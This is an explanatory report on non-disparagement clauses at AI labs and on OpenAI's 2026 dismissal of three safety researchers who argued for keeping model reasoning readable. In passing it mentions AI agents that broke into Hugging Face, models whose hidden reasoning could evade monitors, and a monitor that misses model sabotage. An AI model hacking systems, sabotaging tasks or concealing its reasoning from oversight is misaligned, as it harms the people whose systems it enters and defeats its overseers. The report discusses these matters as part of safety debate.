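Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which presents itself as the lab that takes safety most seriously. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had done something similar to what OpenAI had done. He said he was confident, based on private information he couldn't share, that it had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company and never to reveal that promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but he thought the effect on public debate was about as bad.

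This claim rested on a named person's account of evidence that nobody else could see, but Anthropic's reply made it much stronger. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in the same discussion that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed the terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

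McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, then wrote that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or its terms. He thought McCandlish might not have known about it. Anthropic had since released him from the agreement.

When Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter a few weeks before his disclosure, he said he had no particular warning to give about his current or former employers. Readers did not know that he had signed a secret promise not to criticise Anthropic, one of those former employers. If the promise was still in force that day, he could not have given a warning about Anthropic without breaking it. There is no reason to think he was hiding anything, but a secret ban also makes praise and reassurance less informative, because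 outsiders cannot tell whether the speaker was free to say anything else.

Most people would call Anthropic's arrangement an offer and OpenAI's a threat. Anthropic's severance pay is new money, and an employee who declines it keeps everything she already had. OpenAI threatened to take away vested equity, which was pay for work its staff had already done.

But companies mostly pay severance to people they have dismissed or laid off. These former employees may well have the most to criticise, and some of them will need the money. Their criticism may also be the least reliable, which is probably why companies in many industries pay for non-disparagement promises.

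Anthropic's promise not to enforce the terms over safety is hard to rely on when it is unclear whether a criticism is about safety. An alignment researcher who says that a test was badly designed is clearly raising a safety concern. But if she says that the chief executive misled staff about a release date, or that the company lobbied against a useful law, she has to guess whether Anthropic will agree that it was about safety. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that any future non-disparagement clause would allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause itself. The guarantee about disclosure is easy to apply, and it addresses the secrecy of the older agreements, which was their worst feature.

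### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

The "Right to Warn" letter asked AI labs to give up agreements that bar criticism over risk. More than two years later, some of Google DeepMind's British staff were still working under such an agreement.

The clause became news on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned. She also said that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

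Liguori resigned over military contracts rather than alignment. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she joined the lab in 2023 to work on routing power through the electricity grid, and came to object to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The day after Google announced a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she also told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society was "a terrible idea". The clause did not distinguish between subjects of criticism, so if it covered her opinion of military contracts, it also covered a colleague's opinion that Google's safety research was inadequate.

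Andreas Kirsch published the clause's wording on the day of her interview. He was a senior research scientist who had quit earlier in October, also over military work, and he had signed a confidentiality agreement containing the clause in 2024. In his post on X, he said that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from punishment. He also said that he had challenged the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

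Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to look at their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of people discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". Two of them spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's article, reports that the promise in that contract had no expiry date. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one of the two employees said staff speaking out was often the only way people learned about the harms of AI.

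Many news outlets repeated the story, but almost everything they said about the staff protest came from the Post and its two sources. The evidence for the clause is better. Kirsch published one copy, the Post read a contract, and Google later confirmed that its terms had included a ban that extended beyond employment.

### Google's two concessions

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" removed the part that applied after employment ended from its terms for new hires. Google also said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

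Researchers who have already left, such as Kirsch, have the executive's promise, but their agreements still contain the clause. New hires get a better contract, but the spokesperson mentioned removing only the post-employment part, so they presumably still may not criticise Google while they work there. Employees who joined before the change have the old contract and a promise that will matter when they leave. Staff were asking Google to amend existing agreements, and it did not say whether it would.

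Spider's Web observes that promising not to use a clause is different from deleting it. Another executive could withdraw the promise or read it narrowly. An employee who wants to speak in five years would have to find out whether the promise still held, and probably pay a lawyer to tell her whether she could rely on it.

Google could easily remove the doubt if it means to keep its word, because a company can give up its own rights under a clause without renegotiating thousands of contracts. OpenAI did so with a memo six days after Piper's first article. Google's reluctance to do the same in writing is mild evidence that somebody there still sees a use for the clause, though its legal department may just be slow.

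Google says it has dedicated ways for staff to raise concerns safely, but the order of events also raises the question of how well these work. Kirsch says he used a formal procedure in September without result. The executive's promise came nine days after Kirsch and Liguori went public. However, Google did not say when it had changed the terms for new hires, so it may have been acting on Kirsch's complaint without telling him.

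### What the clause did to people who had forgotten it

One of the anonymous employees doubted that Google could enforce the clause and concluded that, if it couldn't, the clause was there "to basically intimidate people". British law voids such a term to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, writes that the clause appears to be having its intended effect.

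An unenforceable clause does not by itself show that Google meant to intimidate its staff. Companies also keep such clauses for duller reasons, such as using a template that nobody has revised in years. Anthropic described its own terms as standard ones that it had included by default. Better evidence of Google's intent would be a message in which somebody at the company discussed what the clause was for.

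The clause's effect is also uncertain. Some staff discovered it only after Liguori's interview, so it can hardly explain their earlier silence. According to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, however, Kirsch wrote that colleagues were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts prohibited public criticism. Liguori's account was vaguer. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, she told the BBC that people feared retaliation and damage to their careers, and that "you feel you are being watched". People can have that fear without having read their contracts. Google replied that it had strict policies against retaliation.

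DeepMind workers had been organising for months before the clause came up. In May 2026 they called for union recognition, and Paul lists their demands: a restored pledge against AI weapons and surveillance tools, an independent ethics body, and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. He does not list freedom to criticise the company. Few of them may have noticed the clause, or they may have cared more about the weapons.

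Current staff have all had reason to notice the clause since October. The publicity may have made it more of a deterrent to them than before, at least until Google amends their contracts.

### How the agreements compare

The Google column describes the agreements of British staff who joined before the company changed its terms.

| | OpenAI, to May 2024 | Anthropic, to mid-2024 | Google DeepMind, as of November 2026 |
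|---|---|---|---|
| When staff signed | On leaving | Mostly on leaving, with severance | During employment, often as a condition of the job |
| Duration | Life | No end date, according to Habryka | Life |
| Secrecy | Staff could not reveal the agreement | The same in at least one case | No reported ban on revealing it |
| What was at stake | Vested equity, sometimes worth millions | Severance pay | No reported penalty beyond an ordinary claim for breach of contract |
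| Exemption for protected disclosures | None for reports to the US markets regulator, according to whistleblowers | Unknown | None, according to Kirsch |
| Remedy | Release of former staff, except from mutual agreements | Removal from standard agreements, and no enforcement over safety | No enforcement against leavers, and better terms for new hires only |

Unlike former OpenAI staff, Kirsch and Liguori could talk about the clause, which was probably their most important advantage. Within two weeks of their speaking about it, colleagues had compared contracts, a newspaper had read one, and Google had made concessions. OpenAI's ban on revealing its agreement had prevented similar scrutiny and concessions there for years.

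The clauses also differed in when employees signed them. DeepMind's came with the job offer, and it was easier to overlook because new employees don't yet know what they might want to criticise and may give the clause no thought. OpenAI's came when employees were leaving. By then they knew what they had seen at the company, and they also knew how much money their silence was worth to them, which made the clause harder to refuse.

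Non-disparagement clauses have some justification. Spider's Web points out that an employee does not become impartial by criticising her employer. She may misjudge a risk, lack the wider context, or object to a decision the company was entitled to make. But these clauses restrict sound criticism as well as mistaken criticism, and defamation law already gives companies a remedy for damaging falsehoods. None of the three labs defended a lifelong ban once the public knew about it.

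### Rule, use and effect

There is no reasonable doubt that each company had such a rule. The evidence for OpenAI is the documents and Altman's admission, and for Google DeepMind it is the published clause and the company's statement. No text of an Anthropic agreement is public, but a founder confirmed that the terms existed and a former employee described his own.

Nobody has produced a lawsuit, a cancelled unit or a threatening letter showing that any of the three companies enforced its rules by punishing a former employee for criticism. Liguori and Kirsch broke the DeepMind clause in front of a large audience, and there are no reports that Google took action against them.

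There is good evidence that OpenAI pressured people to sign the agreements. It required them to sign, gave them a week, and told at least one man who resisted that he might be unable to sell his equity. OpenAI's statement that "We never clawed anything back" is about whether it punished people afterward, not how it obtained their promises.

How far unenforced clauses actually silence people is a separate problem, which contracts cannot settle.

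### Meta and xAI

A company may use such a clause many years after an employee signs it, as Meta did. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause in 2017. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, which harshly criticized the company's leaders. Meta called the book false and took her to arbitration, and within days an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. Her publisher, which had signed no such agreement, kept selling it.

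The case matters to anyone at an AI lab who has been told not to worry about an old clause, even though the book is not about alignment and Wynn-Williams was not an AI researcher. Meta had not used her agreement for more than seven years, but it needed only a few days to get an order based on it.

No comparable agreement at xAI has become public. This is limited evidence that none exists, because OpenAI's agreement stayed secret until one departing employee was willing to lose $1.7 million.

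## Were safety researchers dismissed for their views?

OpenAI has dismissed several employees who had warned about safety, each time citing a reason other than the warnings. Companies almost never admit to retaliation, and managers may not admit it even to themselves. Courts and investigators therefore have to infer the motive from what the company did before, during and after the dismissal.

### How investigators infer a motive

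Claims that a researcher was dismissed for their views usually begin with timing, since a dismissal a week after a complaint looks worse than one two years later. But timing rarely proves much on its own, because the company may already have been building a case when the employee complained, and some people complain because they can see a dismissal coming.

Comparing the dismissed researcher with other staff is usually more informative. If two engineers broke the same rule and the company dismissed only the one who had criticised the company, breaking the rule was probably not the whole reason. But the two must be comparable, and lawyers can argue for months about whether a senior researcher with access to secret designs is comparable to a colleague without it.

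Investigators also check whether the company followed its own procedures. If it normally warns employees and hears their side before dismissing them, but did neither in this case, it should be able to explain why. Investigators also compare the company's explanations over time. If it gave different reasons to the employee, a newspaper and a court, they may suspect that none of those reasons is true. An explanation that has only become more detailed should not be treated as a change.

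Finally, they look for a written reason for the dismissal, which commits the company to one account that the employee can test. The lack of one is suspicious if the company normally puts its reasons in writing, but many companies don't. Employment in California and almost every other American state is "at will", so an employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason, and its lawyers may well advise it not to give one.

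None of this shows whether the employee was guilty. If a company dismisses a researcher because it honestly but wrongly believes she leaked a secret, many American courts would say that its stated reason was not a pretext. So even if she did nothing wrong, the company may not have dismissed her for her opinions.

### Who has to prove what

American courts use two main methods for dividing up the work of proof, and the choice between them can decide a case.

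The older test comes from a 1973 Supreme Court decision, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. Suppose an engineer reports a danger and her company dismisses her a month later. She must first show that she made a report the law protects, that the company punished her, and that something, such as the timing, suggests a link. The company must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason, for example that she mishandled documents, but it doesn't have to persuade the court that this was the real reason. The engineer must then persuade the court that the stated reason is a pretext and that retaliation is the more probable explanation.

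Under the newer method, she must show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. She does not have to show that it was the main reason, or disprove the company's stated reason. If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. California's general whistleblower statute works this way, and so does the federal law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under that federal law does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

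The two methods can produce different outcomes on the same facts. Suppose a court finds that the engineer's report played a part in her dismissal, but thinks it about 70% likely that the company would have dismissed her over the documents anyway. Under the contributing-factor method, the company loses because 70% falls short of "clear and convincing", which courts take to mean highly probable, though they don't attach a number to it. Under the older method, she could easily lose.

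Both methods apply only to reports that the law protects, and an opinion that a model design is reckless may not qualify. The contributing-factor standard is also much easier to meet than the standard most people have in mind when they say a company dismissed someone for her views.

### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

The most prominent case began with an argument about whether people would still be able to read AI models' reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI used them to reconstruct how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But a model could be built to do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, which might make it more capable.

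Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni jointly led a 2025 paper arguing that AI companies should preserve this visibility. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leading figures from OpenAI and three rival labs. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all later worked on safety at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would make less of the reasoning visible. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to rule out such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, which he did after removing company secrets. This account comes from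 *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, as a contractor METR hired to help read the agents' logs. OpenAI made Korbak its main technical contact for METR. Korbak told colleagues that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically.

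On 1 September the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but hid more of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several people and asked three of them, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had switched on disappearing messages.

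A week later, at the beginning of October, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

### What each researcher says OpenAI told them

Korbak wrote on X on 8 October that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, with no detail about what he had said or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He later told the Journal that the complaint was about dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

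Balesni heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ reported that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, and that he denies leaking any. He and Korbak both say that OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages.

Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She had needed the inbox for an earlier task and had asked the company almost a year before to remove her access, but it had not done so. In September she mistakenly opened a sensitive message to the executive. She says she reported this at once and showed nobody the contents.

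All three say they have never given OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The researchers also sent a letter to the board's safety committee, which they published on 8 October. They denied being the source of the article about Astra. They said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Most of the letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, keep letting its safety researchers talk to those elsewhere, and set clear rules for such conversations.

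### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI said that three people, whom it did not name, had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and acted outside established procedures. In a memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers went public, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

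In a longer statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It would not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself.

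The public has heard fairly specific accounts from the researchers and a general one from the company. This makes the researchers' version easier to believe, and it may well be true, but the imbalance would exist even if it were false. Dismissed employees can tell their own story, while a company that publicly describes an employee's misconduct risks a defamation suit and may reveal the secret it was trying to protect.

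### Testing the signs

The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI dismissed the three after they had spent months arguing for monitorability, and about five weeks after METR's report on Hugging Face embarrassed the company. But the dismissals also came soon after a damaging leak and a week after OpenAI checked their phones. A leak inquiry would naturally begin with the people who knew most about the leaked subject and talked most to outsiders, and at OpenAI these were the people campaigning about it.

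All three had also been outspoken for some time without losing their jobs. Balesni had written on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The blogger thezvi collected these posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* to show how alarmed the three were. The posts are also evidence that OpenAI tolerated public criticism, at least until September.

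Evidence about how OpenAI treated comparable staff could help show whether its stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext, but almost none is public. The security team questioned other people besides the three. If some of them had also exchanged disappearing messages with outside researchers but had never criticised the company, their keeping their jobs would be strong evidence of pretext. If nobody else had exchanged such messages, OpenAI's explanation would be much more plausible. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which suggests that many of his colleagues used them. He would still need to show that OpenAI knew about those colleagues and did nothing.

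The objection to Signal has some basis, however. Korbak was the company's contact for an outside investigation, and his messages to one of the investigators were automatically deleted. By late August OpenAI was also facing official demands for documents about its testing, so its lawyers would have had good reason to want such messages kept. OpenAI has not given this explanation. Deleted messages are poor evidence of a leak, since people who care about privacy delete messages too, but without the messages an employee cannot prove that he said nothing improper. An employer could sincerely lose trust in someone for that reason alone.

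OpenAI investigated before it dismissed anyone, but the three describe no earlier warning. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If so, either it did not consider these good-faith mistakes or it made an exception. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and there is probably a message that would show whether OpenAI gave it. If it did, OpenAI can still object to how he communicated or what he disclosed, but not to the contact itself.

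Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that OpenAI's reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though it dismissed all three at the same hour. The simultaneous meetings are less suspicious than he suggests. One inquiry can uncover three different problems, and a company about to dismiss three colleagues will not want the first to warn the others. The differences would matter more if OpenAI already wanted all three gone and needed a separate excuse for each, but that still has to be proved.

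OpenAI's explanation has always involved sensitive information, and it has been fairly stable except in Wang's case. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's e-mail. The company's first statement mentioned "accessing" information, the statement of 9 October mentioned only handling it, and the spokeswoman then said that the access was not the problem. Perhaps OpenAI objects to something Wang did with what she read, which would reconcile these statements, but she denies having done anything with it except report it. OpenAI's public account has a larger gap in her case than in the other two.

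OpenAI's appeal to privacy explains why it has not told the public what the three did, but it does not justify withholding written reasons from the three themselves. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly, and predicted that it would not. A specific private letter would do OpenAI little harm if its evidence is good. The innocent explanation is legal caution, because anything the company writes could become evidence in a lawsuit. Such caution is normal among American employers, but it would be just as useful to an employer with something to hide.

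### Views, or the way they acted on them

Both sides' accounts are consistent with something between retaliation and an ordinary breach of the rules. Korbak and Balesni believed that AI companies needed a shared commitment to keep models readable, which would require talking to people at other organisations. Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on this, according to the researchers' letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). His contact with Greenblatt was both his way of acting on his view and the conduct that OpenAI's investigators suspected.

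OpenAI could therefore be telling the truth when it says it did not dismiss them for raising concerns, and the two men could also be right that it dismissed them for their safety work. A useful test is whether OpenAI would also have dismissed an engineer with no opinions about alignment who exchanged disappearing messages with a suspected leaker about something else. If so, its rules explain the result. If it would have given him a warning instead, the researchers' advocacy contributed to their dismissal, and that could be enough under the contributing-factor method, provided the law protected what they said.

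The three researchers' letter supports a version of this. They wrote that they had been able to disagree openly, that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on outside experts, and that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", which they worried were now shifting. Their account of past openness is believable partly because people who want to show that their employer punishes dissent have no obvious reason to praise its record. The letter suggests that after a leak and a very public investigation, OpenAI began to treat something it had previously allowed as misconduct. That would be unfair to the three and would frighten their colleagues, but it would not be a policy of dismissing people for their opinions.

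Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good reason for them, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid it.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. METR is to carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to get rid of people who worked with evaluators, but not strong evidence, because by then OpenAI was under heavy political pressure and had promised independent assessments in an accord with the White House. The agreements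 also offer less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged in September, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### The letter from Congress

Twenty House Democrats asked about the dismissals on 29 October, in the letter that also raised the two employees' unheeded warnings about monitoring. They sent Altman eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

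These are good questions, and the one about other dismissals would help provide the missing comparisons. But the members of Congress had already assumed part of the answer when they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". The researchers give a somewhat different account, in which Korbak was doing his job, Balesni had permission, and the official reason for Wang's dismissal concerned an inbox.

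No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December. A company doesn't have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress, so we can infer little from the lack of a public reply, though OpenAI did reply to Representative Casar's earlier letter in August. There is also no public record of a lawsuit by the three. In a lawsuit, their lawyers could request the investigators' notes, the messages in which managers discussed the decision, and the files of the other staff whom the security team questioned.

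California's suit against OpenAI is unlikely to do this for them. The opening pages of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quote current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI but do not mention the dismissals.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". The closest precedent is from April 2024, when the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. The stated reason was that they had leaked information. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman a few months earlier.

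Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a blog post, discusses in detail. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR warned him for doing so. The alleged leak involved a different document, a brainstorm about preparing for advanced AI. He had shared it with three outside researchers for comment the year before his dismissal, after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential in it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

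He also said OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was why he was being fired rather than given another warning. If that is accurate, it is almost enough on its own to meet the contributing-factor test, because the company named the complaint as the deciding reason. OpenAI denied it and said the concerns he had raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure. No public document settles the disagreement.

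In both episodes, a safety researcher had taken his concerns to the board or one of its members, and had also shown outsiders a document after removing what he took to be the secrets. OpenAI then dismissed him over its rules on handling information. The similarity could mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality against critics. It could also mean that safety researchers, who are used to the habits of academic science, repeatedly misjudge what OpenAI considers secret. Vague rules would make both more likely, because honest people would break them by mistake and managers would have more choice about whom to punish.

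thezvi suggests a connection between the episodes. OpenAI told Aschenbrenner what he had done wrong, and the company looked worse when he repeated it. It may have learned to say less. This would explain why nobody gave the three researchers of 2026 a detailed reason, but it works equally well for a company that has been burned by giving an honest explanation and for one that has been caught giving a bad one.

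### Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic material for adults. She worried about harm to users and doubted the company could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

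Her dispute was about product safety, not alignment, and her alleged offence is easier to separate from her views than in the other cases. Safety staff share documents with outside researchers as part of their work, so it is difficult to separate the alleged offence of Korbak or Balesni from their views. Discrimination against a colleague has no such connection with a view about erotica. An investigator could examine whether the colleague had a real complaint without knowing anything about adult mode. If there was one, the remaining question would be whether OpenAI has dismissed other executives over similarly serious complaints. Outsiders don't know the answer to either question, and her opposition to the plan is consistent with any of the possible answers.

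### An exit over the opposite view

Michael Druggan, an engineer at xAI, appears to have lost his job because he was too accepting of human extinction. In 2025 he wrote on X that he would regard a truly superintelligent AI as a worthy successor to humanity. He left xAI soon afterwards, and Musk attributed his departure to philosophical disagreements. It is unclear from the public exchange whether xAI dismissed him or he agreed to go.

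If we take Musk's remark at face value, this is a more direct case of a lab parting with someone over his views than any of the OpenAI dismissals. Nobody alleged a leak or an improperly opened e-mail. Few people complained, presumably because most people would rather not have an engineer with that opinion building powerful AI. A company can reasonably care about what its staff want the technology to do, just as a hospital cares whether its doctors want patients to live. But a lab could use the same principle to remove someone who thinks the whole project is reckless. People who accept the principle in Druggan's case can object to other dismissals over views about AI only if the view didn't make the employee less fit for the job, or if the public needed to hear it.

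### What the cases show together

None of these cases proves that a lab dismisses researchers because they are worried about alignment. The OpenAI dismissals show that a safety researcher can lose his job over his dealings with outsiders, even when he believes he had permission and had removed the secrets. OpenAI has dismissed researchers for this reason at least twice in three years, and it has not publicly shown what harm the disclosure did in either case.

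How alarming the dismissals are depends on how many people disagree with their employers and keep their jobs, and those cases seldom make the news. In July 2026 Wang and 1,385 other people signed the letter asking for AI development to be paced, and she guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading labs. Labs do not appear to have dismissed many of them. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. If that is true, most people who do roughly what Korbak and Balesni did have not suffered for it, and the three who were dismissed were either unlucky, unusually prominent or guilty of something that OpenAI has not disclosed.

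But some dismissals also go unreported. Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni and Wang were well known in their field and could expect to find other work after a public quarrel. A junior engineer whose manager pushed her out after she complained would risk more by speaking publicly and reach fewer people. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement would also have forbidden her to criticise the company at all. The public cases are therefore a poor guide to the total, which could be higher or lower.

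The earlier likelihood-ratio example, which used invented figures, put the chance of retaliation in a single ambiguous dismissal well below one half. The estimate should be higher for the real dismissals of October 2026, mainly because of the missing written reasons and the confusion over Wang's access to the inbox. But the evidence does not justify the confidence of many outside commentators, some of whom relied on OpenAI's reputation before either side had given any details. The best evidence is probably in the files on the other employees whom the security team questioned that September. A former xAI engineer who sued that company in June 2026 may be able to obtain similar records if the case reaches discovery, but nobody outside OpenAI has yet seen the records relevant to the three researchers.

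## Do companies change or block what their researchers publish?

AI labs review research before staff may publish it, so managers can soften or block a finding without threatening anyone. There is good evidence that Google did this in 2020, because reporters compared a draft with the published version. The later complaints about OpenAI and Google DeepMind rest on what people have told journalists or written themselves, and none identifies an alignment paper that a company blocked.

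### How publication review works

Details differ between labs and change over time, but a paper usually goes through roughly these steps:

1. The authors submit a draft to the company, often with a conference deadline approaching.
2. A manager or senior researcher reads it. If the subject is delicate, lawyers, security staff, and policy or public relations teams may read it too.
3. The reviewers approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse permission.
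4. The authors can revise, argue, appeal to someone more senior or withdraw the paper. If they publish without permission, they may lose their jobs.

A company can have at least four good reasons to change or block a paper. The paper may reveal a trade secret, such as an unpublished training method, or a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. It may contain dangerous detail, such as working instructions for removing a model's safeguards, or it may be wrong.

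Suppose a team finds that its lab's monitoring tool misses 30% of the cases in which a model sabotages a task (an invented figure). If a reviewer deletes the description of how the tool works, she has removed a secret, and readers still learn about the 30%. But if she has the team write that the tool "catches most sabotage" instead of giving the figure, she has changed the conclusion. The new wording is true, but it protects no secret and gives readers a better opinion of the tool than the team has.

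Some deletions leave the conclusion in place but remove the evidence for it. Outside evaluators also face deletions. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. But the terms Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November, as quoted by thezvi, rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Correcting errors is the hardest of the four reasons to assess, because it is the only one that can justify changing a conclusion. A reviewer who dislikes a finding can nearly always object to something in the paper, and the objection is sometimes correct.

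### Timnit Gebru's paper

The best-known dispute over a lab's publication review happened at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's twelve-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper arguing, among other things, that AI systems that imitate human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google told her to withdraw it. She questioned the order, and by early December she no longer worked there. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

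Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, explained the decision in an e-mail to staff, which he later put online, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Dean's e-mail along with one from Gebru. Dean wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental cost of large models but not later work on making them more efficient, and raised concerns about bias without mentioning recent attempts to reduce it.

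An academic referee might well make both objections. But the usual remedy for missing references is to add them, and Google instead asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Dean also thought the paper dwelled on harms and neglected the efforts to address them. Whether balance was an honest standard depends on whether Google also held back papers that dwelled on benefits and neglected harms.

Dean also said that teams had to allow two weeks for review. Gebru's paper went into review on 7 October and got its initial approval the next day. Vice reported that Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employee activists, responded with data from Google's own reviews, in which most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. If the activists counted correctly, lateness cannot explain why Google stopped this paper, though Dean's main objection was to its quality.

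The evidence includes Dean's written reasons and Gebru's e-mail, which record what each side said but don't establish why Google acted. It is therefore less clear than Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute suggested when she told Vice there was "no question" that Google had used research censorship to retaliate against Gebru. The paper was about bias and environmental impact, not alignment.

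### The "sensitive topics" review

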